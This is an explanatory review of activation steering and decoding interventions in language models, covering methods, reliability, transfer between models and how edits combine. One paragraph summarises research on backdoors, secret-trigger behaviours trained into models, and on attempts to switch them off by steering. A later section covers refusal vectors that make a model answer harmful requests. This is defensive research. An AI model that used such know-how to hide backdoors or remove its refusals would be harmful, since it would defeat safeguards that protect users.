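### Function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models

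Da Silva and colleagues tested the other two methods on 11 tasks: giving a word's opposite, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital, and translating single words between English and four other languages in both directions. They measured each model's accuracy with the vector and no examples, then divided it by the same model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt, so a model's weakness in Italian doesn't count against the vector.

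The search was much larger than for DoLa. It covered function vectors at every layer, with eight settings for the number of attention heads (2 to 1,024) and eight strengths (0.5 to 64), or up to 2,048 combinations for a model with 32 layers. Task vectors require choosing only the layer. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs that reached each level at their best setting.

| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default heads and strength | Function vector, full search | Task vector |
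|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| At least 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

With the default number of heads and strength, a function vector came close to replacing five examples in only one case out of five. The search raised this to about half, but that figure is optimistic because the search took the best of 2,048 noisy scores. Each test had only 50 words, so a single lucky answer adds two percentage points. The figure would probably be lower if the settings were tuned on one set of words and the vector was used on another. In a quarter of cases, even the best setting achieved less than half of what five examples do, and putting five word pairs in a prompt takes almost no effort.

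There was little pattern in the failures. Function vectors did badly in many models at translating out of English. It is unclear whether the methods work better in large models. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models they were tested on with 13 billion parameters or more, but Gemma 2 27B did especially badly with function vectors. Da Silva and colleagues could not run task vectors on Gemma 2 because of changes in the software library.

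### Which explanations did they check?

All three methods make assumptions about how models work internally. Da Silva and colleagues tested several of these assumptions, and also whether some differences between models could explain the results.

| Possible explanation | What they did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| True answers don't emerge gradually across layers, as DoLa assumes | Tracked the probability of correct and incorrect answers at each layer | Both stay low, then start to rise at the same layer |
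| A task isn't confined to a few attention heads | Varied the number of heads in the function vector | True of some models and tasks |
| The best layer differs between models | Tried every layer | It varies widely, and some models respond at none |
| Training after pretraining changes how a model responds | Compared raw models with their post-trained versions | Function vectors work better on average, task vectors worse |
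| A second stage of pretraining makes answers emerge suddenly | Compared saved versions of OLMo | No clear difference between the stages |
| Architecture, such as the number of heads or the vocabulary size | Compared the models' specifications | No visible pattern |
| The amount, quality or style of training data | Nothing | Conjecture |

The result on answer probabilities fits DoLa's failure well. In the earlier example, DoLa picks Olympia over Seattle because Seattle is already probable at an early layer and Olympia isn't. If both cities are improbable until the same late layer, dividing by the early probabilities does little to separate them. Da Silva and colleagues measured this pattern directly, but it is still an inference that the pattern causes the failure, because they couldn't change it to see whether DoLa recovered.

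The evidence about attention heads is more direct. GPT-J, studied extensively in the original work on function vectors, nearly reaches its best score on the capitals task with a vector built from 2 of its 448 heads. In Mistral v0.3 7B, the vector has little effect on the same task until it includes 128 of 1,024 heads. It keeps improving up to 512 heads, half of the total, so a method that selects only a handful of heads can't work well on such a model.

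Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It improves function vectors but weakens task vectors, so whether chat models are easier to steer depends on the method. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that post-training spreads information over more attention heads, since post-trained models have the largest advantage when the function vector includes many heads. They didn't test this explanation separately.

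The check on pretraining stages used only OLMo, because none of the other models had public weights from different points in training. OLMo's answers already emerged suddenly after 100 billion tokens, long before the second stage. This counts against the idea that the second stage causes the suddenness in OLMo, but it is little evidence about the other models.

The paper's own figures loosely support the conjecture about training data. DoLa improved only two models on TruthfulQA, Pythia and Llama 1, which were trained on 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens. Every other model in that test with a published token count was trained on at least 2 trillion. But Pythia and Llama 1 are also the oldest of the ten models, and they differ from the rest in many other ways. A low starting score doesn't seem to be enough for DoLa to help, because OLMo started slightly below Llama 1 and gained nothing.

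### DoLa on an encoder-decoder model

All of these models have the same basic design. Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, adapted DoLa to FLAN-T5, which is built differently. Its encoder processes the whole input, and its decoder then writes the output, using the encoder's result at every layer. They tested the adapted method on IFEval, a set of instructions, such as ending a text with a given phrase, for which a program can check whether the output complies.

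| Model | Plain | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Small | 20.4% | 22.9% |
| FLAN-T5-Base | 26.4% | 23.0% |
| FLAN-T5-Large | 26.9% | 26.7% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 28.8% | 25.3% |

The smallest model gained, and two of the larger ones lost about as much or more. Sun and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the decoder's intermediate layers, whose predictions fluctuate as they take in information from the encoder. In one case, the word "lacking", which the instruction required, ranked 192nd in the vocabulary at layer 2, 5,585th at layer 8, 180th at layer 22 and 5th at the final layer. The contrast moved it to first because its rank rose late.

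In another case, the prompt asked for a blog post that ended with a specified line. FLAN-T5-XL without DoLa wrote only that line, which passes the test. With DoLa, it wrote something more like a blog post but left out the line, so it failed. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from answers that read better but break the one rule the program checks.

Sun and colleagues had far more success with a steering vector, which raised FLAN-T5-Large's score from 52.0% to 99.7% on prompts that ask for an unfamiliar ending to a well-known proverb. They conclude that steering can succeed in this design where contrastive decoding fails, but the two sets of scores come from different benchmarks. The proverb task has a right and a wrong token for every example, which makes a vector unusually easy to build. They also searched for the best layer on the test prompts.

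### Steering recipes on newer models

Building a steering vector on a new model requires choosing a layer, and a common rule of thumb is to use the middle one. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to make Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 1B answer "Paris" to prompts whose correct answer is London. The vector had no effect on either model at the middle layer, but it redirected the answers at a later layer (the 22nd of 26 in Gemma).

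Billa found the later layers with a measure that requires no training. The measure is how often the correct token already ranks first when the model's output matrix is applied to a layer's activations. Across 24 concepts, its highest value at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Steering worked for the continent a place belongs to but had almost no effect for whether a number is odd or even.

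The measure also predicted results across models. Values from Qwen 1.5B had a rank correlation of 0.85 with steering success on Llama 8B, so researchers could screen concepts on a small model before working on a large one. Billa tested this only on single-token answers, and some correlation is to be expected because both the measure and the steering effect concern the answer token's probability. The middle layer did work in a small Llama model when the target was refusal instead of a fact, so the rule of thumb may work better for some behaviours than for factual answers.

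The strength needs retuning too. For trained RePS vectors, Xu and colleagues used strengths from 10 to 24 on Gemma 2 9B and from 1 to 8 on the Qwen and Llama models, across 24 sentiment targets. They seem to have searched a higher range on Gemma, which may explain part of the gap. But even for the simple difference of averages, where the search ranges overlap, one target used a strength of 6 on Gemma and 1 on the other two models.

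Steering itself carries over to larger and newer models. The audit *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (August 2026) found a positive effect in all five large models it covered. On the audit's scale, the effect was 22.9 for Gemma 2 27B and between 4.5 and 7.1 for Qwen 2.5 72B, Qwen3 32B, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The audit tried only a coarse set of steering strengths on models this large, so the figures are better evidence that steering has some effect in each model than that Gemma is the easiest to steer.

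How well a recipe carries over also depends on its purpose. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) add a random vector during generation as a hidden signature, then train a classifier to identify from the model's activations which of two vectors was used. They chose the layer separately for each model but used the same strength for all of them. On long-form answers to questions, the classifier scored 100% for Ministral 3 8B, 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, 95.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 85.3% for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with about 50% for guessing. Model size mattered more here than family. The task is forgiving because the vector only has to leave a recognisable trace, not push the text towards a particular meaning.

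Switching off a backdoor is much harder. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, a post of 24 November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to suppress backdoors by steering 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in a detector for backdoored models. Pushing along it was no more effective than pushing in random directions. They also found no single push that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left those models usable.

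They had more success deriving the direction from the trigger itself, but a user who only suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. The failure resembles the result with ITI's probes, where a direction that detected truth well worked poorly for steering. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a recipe may seem to carry over when it has made the new model worse.

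### Moving a finished vector between models

In all of these tests, researchers built the intervention separately for each model. They can't simply reuse one model's vector in another. The vector may have the wrong length, since the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per position in Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Even if the lengths match, the same direction can represent different things, because each model's coordinates depend on its own training. Proxy-tuning avoids the problem by working on logits, which refer to the same tokens in any two models with the same vocabulary. Activations have no such common reference, so transferring a vector requires learning a map from one model's activations to the other's.

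Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, ran pairs of models on the same prompts from a set of 1,030 conversations and recorded both models' activations at the last token. They then trained a small network to predict one model's activations from the other's. For each layer it predicts, the network takes a weighted mixture of the other model's layers, with weights that depend on the input, and converts the mixture into the predicted model's coordinates.

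Suppose model A has a steering edit f, such as adding a vector, and model B has none. With M(B→A) and M(A→B) as the maps in the two directions, the edited activation in B is approximately

h' = M(A→B)[ f( M(B→A)[h] ) ]

The software translates B's activation into A's space, applies the edit there and translates the resulting change back. It needs both maps, but it doesn't have to run model A.

Sudakov and colleagues trained maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested whether the activation a map predicted was closer to the real activation for the same prompt than to those for other prompts. Predictions from smaller to larger models passed this test 81% of the time when the maps mixed layers, compared with 69% when each layer was matched with the one at the same relative depth, a common choice in earlier work. Mixing layers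 helped most when the two models came from different families. Pairs that included Gemma did consistently worse.

A good match on this test doesn't guarantee that an intervention will still work in another model. Sudakov and colleagues moved a steering vector for one behaviour between models. On three sets of prompts, its average effect was larger with their maps than with any other mapping method they tried. They also moved a linear classifier that detects hallucinated answers. It scored between 0.66 and 0.69 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which was better than with the other maps but too weak to rely on. Alignment quality also varied between model pairs, so an average over many pairs is a poor guide to any one of them.

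Each pair of models needs its own maps, and training them requires access to the activations of both models. Someone who has one vector and the examples used to make it will probably find it easier to compute the vector again on the new model. A map makes more sense for a large collection of vectors and detectors, or for a vector whose examples are no longer available.

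## Why does one steering vector help some inputs and harm others?

A steering vector adds the same numbers to the activations for every input, but the later layers process the sum of the vector and the activations that the input produced. The same vector can therefore make the intended answer more likely on one question and less likely on another, even in the same model. An average hides this difference. If a vector raises the intended answer's logit by 3 on six questions and lowers it by 1 on four, the average is still a gain of 1.4.

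Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure the problem systematically. They built CAA vectors for Llama 2 7B chat and Qwen 1.5 14B chat from 40 datasets, most of them about a single trait, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each question has one answer that matches the trait (y⁺) and one that doesn't (y⁻). For every input they computed

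m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. They call its slope the steerability. With a slope of 1, each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of y⁺ against y⁻ by e, or about 2.7. With a negative slope, the vector pushes the wrong way, and the input is "anti-steerable".

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. An input counts as anti-steerable whether its logit difference falls by 0.01 or by enough to flip the answer, so the share of anti-steerable inputs does not measure how many answers got worse.

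Part of the variation comes from the question format. Tan and colleagues built their vectors from questions whose intended answer was A as often as B, which should have cancelled out the effect of the letter. Yet the vector for accepting harmless changes to one's goals still worked better when the intended answer was B, and another vector worked better when it was A. Even with a balanced vector, each input still has its own intended letter, and the model's response depends on the input as well as the vector. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it had no known cause.

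They also added instructions that told the model to show or avoid the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer without the instructions mostly stayed easy, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the average effect was weaker. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly on them. This is a problem in practice, because people usually steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

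### Better training prompts don't solve it

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried to get more reliable vectors from the same Llama model and 36 datasets by changing the training prompts. A training prompt could end with the answer already filled in, begin with an instruction to show or avoid the trait, or include five worked examples. These elements, alone and in combination, give seven prompt types.

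Every prompt type had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. Depending on the prompt type, between 29% and 43% of test inputs moved the wrong way. That share varied more between datasets, from 3% to 50%, so the trait mattered more than the prompt. More training data wouldn't have helped much either. The longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), found that about 150 training pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500.

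The seven vectors for a trait often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. They tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, but not always on the same inputs. For some pairs of prompt types, the inputs that responded best to one vector tended to respond worst to the other. Braun concludes that unreliability is mainly a property of how the model represents the trait. This is consistent with the share of inputs that go wrong, but which inputs go wrong also seems to depend on the vector.

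### When the training examples disagree

A CAA vector v is the mean of the activation differences Δ(i), one for each training pair. Directional agreement measures how closely they point the same way as their mean:

agreement = (1/n) Σ (Δ(i) · v) / (‖Δ(i)‖ ‖v‖), summing over i = 1 to n

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. If two differences each have length 1, their mean lies halfway between them, whether the angle between them is 20 or 120 degrees.

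| | 20 degrees apart | 120 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the mean | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Cosine of each difference with the mean | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Movement along each original difference at strength 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

Averaging the two differences cancels the parts that point in opposite directions. Because the differences are 120 degrees apart, their average is half as long as either one and points 60 degrees away from both. It therefore moves each example's activation only a quarter of the intended distance in the intended direction. Multiplying the strength by four makes up the distance, but it also pushes each activation 1.73 times that distance sideways, which may change something else.

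Steering with v moves an input backwards along its own difference if that difference lies more than 90 degrees from v, and raising the strength pushes the input further the wrong way. Such an input would have to differ from the nearest training example by more than 80 degrees in the first case, but 30 degrees is enough in the second.

In real datasets, the individual differences point in widely varying directions. Braun divided their average length by the length of v and got about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, those ratios would correspond to agreements of 0.5 and less than 0.25, so even the best datasets are closer to the 120-degree pair than to the 20-degree one. The lengths varied by a similar proportion in all the datasets, which suggests that disagreement in direction, rather than variation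 in length, makes some datasets harder to steer.

The second predictor is how cleanly the positive and negative examples separate along v. Project every activation onto v, call the results p⁺ and p⁻, and compute

d′ = |mean(p⁺) − mean(p⁻)| / √(½ (var(p⁺) + var(p⁻)))

If the two means are 2 apart, d′ is 4 when each group has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 1 when each has a standard deviation of 2. If both groups are normally distributed, a cutoff halfway between the means misclassifies about 2% of examples in the first case and 31% in the second.

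Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ each correlated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Braun also found that trained classifiers could completely separate the groups even in hard datasets. But a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, so this result doesn't show that a better steering direction exists.

### How strong are the predictors?

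Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, put numbers on the relationship, using six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets. Their measure of separation is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones)

Unlike d′, it counts scatter in every direction, not just along v. They computed both measures for every dataset at every layer and correlated them with steerability on separate test questions.

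| | Range over six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR, ordinary correlation | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SNR, rank correlation | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Agreement, ordinary correlation | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Agreement, rank correlation | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The column that controls for the dataset mostly reflects differences between layers, so it is useful for choosing a layer. The last column is more useful for deciding whether a trait is worth steering at all. Two other, more elaborate geometric measures did worse.

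Some of the correlation between SNR and steerability follows from their definitions. Steerability is the effect per unit of strength, so a longer v scores higher because it moves the activations further, and the numerator of SNR is the squared length of v. On the personality datasets, though, SNR predicted steerability better than the squared length alone for five of the six models.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations around a known feature direction. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely v matched that direction, which suggests that these measures reflect how well averaging recovers the feature's direction. But the artificial data always contained a single correct direction, and a real trait may not have one.

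A steering vector can separate examples well and still have the wrong sign. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) examined vectors for individual attention heads, where ITI makes its edits, in three models and for five concepts. Some vectors separated the examples well but reliably suppressed the concept when added and promoted it when subtracted. The average effect was reversed, not just the effect on a few unusual inputs. ITI shifts many heads at once, so reversed vectors counteract the others.

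Torop and colleagues can find the reversed vectors without generating any text. They steer one attention head and check whether the activations of later heads move towards the concept or away from it. Flipping the sign of the reversed vectors improved inference-time intervention (ITI) in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

### Does steering recreate the model's own computation?

If adding v put the model into the state it normally reaches when it performs a task, we might expect later layers to process that state as usual. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this for function vectors, which stand in for worked examples. A Qwen model received examples of turning verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model received examples of translating English into Spanish. A second version of each prompt had its answers shuffled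 to hide the task.

They then tried to restore the right answer on 64 shuffled prompts per model. As a reference, they copied the final token's activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled one at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table gives each intervention's gain as a share of the reference gain.

| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation at this layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
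| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |

At the strengths that worked, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The model's own activation had almost no effect at that layer, while a far larger push had a strong effect. So the vectors did not work by reproducing the activation the model would have had there.

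The test covers one task and one layer per model, both chosen because the function vector worked well there. Task vectors, which also copy a single activation, work in many models at a suitable layer, so the copy might have worked at a later layer. The reference also has an advantage, because replacing the last layer's activation, as it does, nearly determines the answer.

In another experiment, Shih and colleagues kept the task but changed which label stood for which answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them, and part of it still favoured the old label. A vector like this therefore helps on inputs where the usual label is correct and harms the rest.

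### Does choosing the examples help?

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, tried building refusal vectors from a model's own fine-tuning data. Of the two models they used, Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, only Tülu's fine-tuning data are public. They built each vector from 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers. They scored each vector by the share of prompts where it could flip the model's response at one or more of the strengths tried, averaged over making the model answer harmful requests and making it refuse harmless ones.

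On Tülu, vectors from three of its own fine-tuning datasets scored 0.92 to 0.99, and vectors from four other datasets scored 0.73 to 0.98. The average gap was about 0.07, but it falls to about 0.01 without one weak dataset. On Llama, the gap between the same two groups was 0.09, although none of the seven datasets is known to be in Llama's training data. Familiarity with the examples therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap.

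When the original data are unavailable, a user could try to select examples that the model probably saw in training. Bodin and colleagues ranked the pooled examples by several measures designed to detect such examples, then compared the top 128 of each kind with random draws of the same size. On Tülu, selection raised the score by only 0.009 to 0.014, and the uncertainty interval for the largest gain included zero. On Llama, selection lowered the score by 0.06 to 0.45. A random draw from a good dataset is therefore a sensible default.

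A prompt counts as flipped if any steering strength succeeds, so even the high scores don't mean that one strength works for every input. With vectors from random draws on Tülu, the median strength needed was 1 on one set of harmless prompts and 5 on another.

### What to check before using a vector

Computing agreement and separation takes almost no extra computation, because anyone who has built a vector already has the activations. Both measures are useful for comparing layers or datasets on one model and dropping the worst. But a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56% of the variation in steerability, and neither measure has an established threshold above which a vector is safe. The evidence is also correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions. The main limitation is that both measures describe a vector as a whole, so they can't identify which inputs it will harm.

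To find the inputs that a steering vector harms, developers can run held-out examples from the intended use with and without the vector, using the real system prompt and the chosen strength. They can then count how often the vector shifts the model's behavior in the wrong direction and how often it makes the answer worse. If the true share is 10%, an estimate from 500 inputs will usually be within three percentage points of it. It helps to split the counts by topic and answer format, because a low overall share can hide a group on which the vector nearly always fails.

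Increasing the steering strength is a poor way to fix these failures. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts barely responded at standard strengths. A strength of 8 moved nearly all of them, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic. *IDEEA* (2026) instead treats the single shared direction as the main limitation, and chooses a direction for each input by matching its activations to clusters. Input-dependent methods, including DSAS, can still steer an input wrongly, so they need the same input-by-input test as a fixed vector.

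## What does it mean for two methods to be compatible?

The PPLM paper says that users can combine controllers freely. Calling two methods compatible can mean that they can run in the same system, that applying them in either order gives the same result, or that their benefits add up, and evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

Whether two methods can run together depends mostly on access and format. For example, a system that exposes both activations and next-token probabilities can apply a steering vector and a truncation rule. But methods that can run together may still work against each other. RAST and *DoubtLess* push a large model's logits in opposite directions on tokens that start another round of checking. A program could apply both without an error, but their effects would partly cancel.

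### Four scores and one number

To find out whether benefits add up, researchers need four scores on the same test. The interaction is

interaction = score with both − score with A − score with B + score with neither

Suppose the unedited model scores 50, A alone 56, B alone 55 and both together 58. The pair scores higher than either method alone, but its gain of 8 is less than the sum of the separate gains, 6 + 5 = 11. The interaction is therefore 58 − 56 − 55 + 50 = −3.

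All four scores are necessary. If a paper adds its new method B to an established method A and leaves out B alone, the other three scores fit very different stories:

| B alone | Interaction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0 | The gains add up |
| 55 | −3 | The gains partly overlap |
| 58 | −6 | A adds nothing to B |
| 61 | −9 | A makes B worse |

A missing baseline causes the same problem. If A alone scores 56, B alone scores 55 and the two together score 58, the interaction is −3 if the baseline is 50 and zero if it is 53. When A and B have different goals, such as politeness and accuracy, each goal needs its own four scores.

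The result can also depend on the benchmark. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) measures how much typing errors and non-native phrasing in prompts harm performance, both separately and together. The joint harm was smaller than the sum of the separate harms on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but close to the sum on GSM8K.

Chance affects an interaction more than it affects any single score. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 2 points, the interaction has a standard error of 4 points, which is larger than the −3 interaction above. Using the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces the error. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of five training choices for small models, compares interactions with a margin for random variation and checks the largest ones in a second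 run. Its measure is half the interaction defined here, so comparing figures between papers requires checking the definition each one uses.

### Scores near a ceiling

A score with an upper limit can produce an interaction even when the underlying effects add perfectly. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the log-odds of the intended answer, and together they add exactly 4:

| | Unlikely answer at the start | Even chance at the start |
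|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.8% | 50.0% |
| A or B alone | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| Both | 50.0% | 98.2% |
| Interaction in log-odds | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction in percentage points | +28 | −28 |

The same two methods seem to reinforce each other in one column and interfere with each other in the other. The accuracy scores of 50, 56, 55 and 58 are too low for a ceiling effect to matter much, and the interaction is still negative, at about −0.12, when the scores are converted to log-odds.

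Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They combined CAA vectors for personality traits with up to 128 worked examples in the prompt, and fitted

log-odds of the trait = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples and the other symbols are fitted constants. The formula has no interaction term, yet its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. With many examples in the prompt, the probability was near its ceiling at every steering strength, so the vector seemed to do almost nothing. The formula describes averages over many questions, and it failed at large strengths.

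### Which edits commute?

Two edits commute if swapping them leaves the result unchanged. Adding fixed numbers s and t to the logits commutes, because

(z + s) + t = (z + t) + s

The log-odds between any two tokens then change by exactly the sum of the changes each method makes on its own. This holds only within a single step, because a different token changes the text that the next step continues.

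Even when two edits' effects on the logits add exactly, their benefits may not. Suppose that under greedy decoding the correct token's logit is 1.5 below the highest, and each edit raises it by 1. Neither edit corrects the answer alone, but the two together do, so the interaction (the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains) is +1 correct answer. If the gap is only 0.5, either edit alone corrects the answer, and the interaction is −1.

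When one method removes tokens below a probability threshold and another adds to the logits, the result can depend on which is applied first. Take three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, a rule that removes any token below a tenth of the top probability, and an edit that adds 1.39 to the last token's logit, which quadruples its odds. If the edit comes first, the last token rises to 17% and is kept. If the rule comes first, the threshold is 6%, so the token is removed and no finite addition to its logit can bring it back. Applying temperature before or after truncation can change the result for the same reason.

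Activation edits can commute or not, depending on their form. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, write many steering methods as a rule for each single number a in an activation:

new a = ωa + β

ActAdd, CAA and ITI all have ω = 1, so they only add, and at the same layer they commute. AURA, which dampens neurons that respond to toxic text, multiplies and adds nothing. If a is 4, adding 2 and then halving gives 3, while halving and then adding 2 gives 4. In general, applying edit 1 before edit 2 instead of after it changes the result by

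(ω₂ − 1)β₁ − (ω₁ − 1)β₂

which is zero when both edits only add.

Edits at different layers always apply in the same order, because layer 10 runs before layer 20. But whoever prepares the edits can compute the later one with the earlier one switched on or off. Rodríguez and colleagues found that computing later edits with the earlier ones switched on gave better control than computing all the edits on the unedited model.

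### Why small activation edits nearly add

Adding a small vector v to an activation h gives logits of approximately

z(h + v) ≈ z(h) + Jv

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each entry of h. With a second small vector u,

z(h + u + v) ≈ z(h) + Ju + Jv

so the effects on the logits add. As *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out, the approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the edit. The lowest-order term that involves both u and v grows with the product of their strengths. Halving both strengths therefore roughly halves each separate effect but quarters the interaction.

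*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt et al., 2026) gives a minimal example of two edits that interact. A program copies a number x and multiplies the two copies, much as attention multiplies one quantity by another. One edit adds δ₁ to x before the copying, and the other adds δ₂ to one of the copies. Their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects by δ₁δ₂, which is the interaction. If x is 10 and both edits are 0.1, the separate effects are 2.01 and 1, and the interaction is 0.01. If both edits are 10, the separate effects are 300 and 100, and the interaction is 100.

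The effects of two edits add exactly at any strength only if the logits depend linearly on the edited vector, as they do in the simplified model analysed in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). Real models have nonlinear layers, and edits that work are often large, as with the function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested.

Evidence from real models is mixed on whether effects add. Ernst and colleagues used a first-order estimate to pick the 16 neurons in Llama 3.2 3B that should help most with translating English into French. Some of them instead lowered the correct answer's logit, and pairs of neurons in different layers interacted. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports nearly additive effects for edits to separate groups of model components. A regression without interaction terms explained 57.2% of the variation in the outcome, and adding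 those terms raised this only to 57.8%. Whole steering vectors often combine badly, so for any particular pair, measuring the four scores is safer than relying on the approximation.

### Language model arithmetic

Because additions to the logits are exact, they are a convenient basis for combining controls. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, let users write a formula whose terms are models, prompted versions of a model, or classifiers. FUDGE, for example, becomes M + C, where M is the main model and C a classifier. For terms that supply next-token distributions, the combined distribution is

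p(w) ∝ exp( Σ f(i) log q(i, w) / Σ f(i) ), summing over the terms i

where q(i, w) is the probability that term i gives to token w, and f(i) is the term's weight. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that this distribution minimises the weighted sum of its divergences from the separate ones. The terms commute, so the software can evaluate them in any order.

M(formal) is the model M with a prompt asking for formal language. Because the sum is divided by the total weight, M + M(formal) averages the two sets of log-probabilities instead of adding them. A classifier term doesn't count towards the total weight.

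The framework also has a non-linear operator, the union, which takes the larger of two probabilities for each token. To reduce toxicity, Dekoninck and colleagues use

M − 0.96 · union(M(toxic), M)

where M(toxic) is the model with a prompt that asks for toxic text. The weights total 0.04, so the division multiplies everything by 25. Tokens that the toxic prompt makes no more likely keep their proportions to one another. If the toxic prompt doubles a token's probability, the formula divides that token's weight by 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The coefficient of 0.96 looks like a moderate penalty, but it comes close to a ban on such tokens.

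Their experiments supply all four scores for combining the union formula with a classifier. Llama 2 13B either replied to toxic forum messages or continued film reviews in the opposite tone. The gains below are on scales from 0 to 1:

| Goal | Classifier alone | Union alone | Sum | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | 0.054 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.116 | −0.025 |
| More positive | 0.064 | 0.129 | 0.193 | 0.202 | +0.009 |
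| More negative | 0.097 | 0.187 | 0.284 | 0.242 | −0.042 |

The two controls together beat either one alone in all nine cases, which include the same tests on Pythia 12B and MPT 7B. Their combined gain was between 79% and 105% of the sum of their separate gains. It was less than the sum in eight cases, so the interaction was negative in those, though the smallest interactions could be due to chance. The two controls are therefore worth combining, but their benefits usually overlap.

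### Composable Interventions

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested whether order matters across 417 combinations of methods. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three kinds of change: knowledge editing, which replaces facts; unlearning, which removes hazardous knowledge; and compression, which deletes weights or stores them with fewer bits. They applied two methods in both orders and computed two measures. Order-free error is 1 minus the score in the better order, and order sensitivity is the difference between the scores in the two orders. Both measures can also be computed over a range of settings.

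The scores below are derived from the two published measures and show how well the model gives the newly edited answers, with a maximum of 1. Wanda deletes 25% of the weights, and AWQ and GPTQ store each weight in 4 bits.

| Editing method | Compression method | Better order | Other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | AWQ | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| MEMIT | Wanda | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ | 0.79 | 0.43 |
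| LoRA | GPTQ | 0.58 | 0.21 |

No single order of applying the methods worked best throughout. Editing generally worked better before compression with GPTQ but after compression with AWQ, while unlearning usually worked better before compression. Stronger compression made edits less successful, and unlearning was often harder in compressed models. Editing combined well with the unlearning method RMU, where the order changed edit success by at most 0.01. General benchmarks did not reflect much of the effect of combining methods. For MEMIT and Wanda, the order changed edit success by 0.24 but made no visible difference to the MMLU score.

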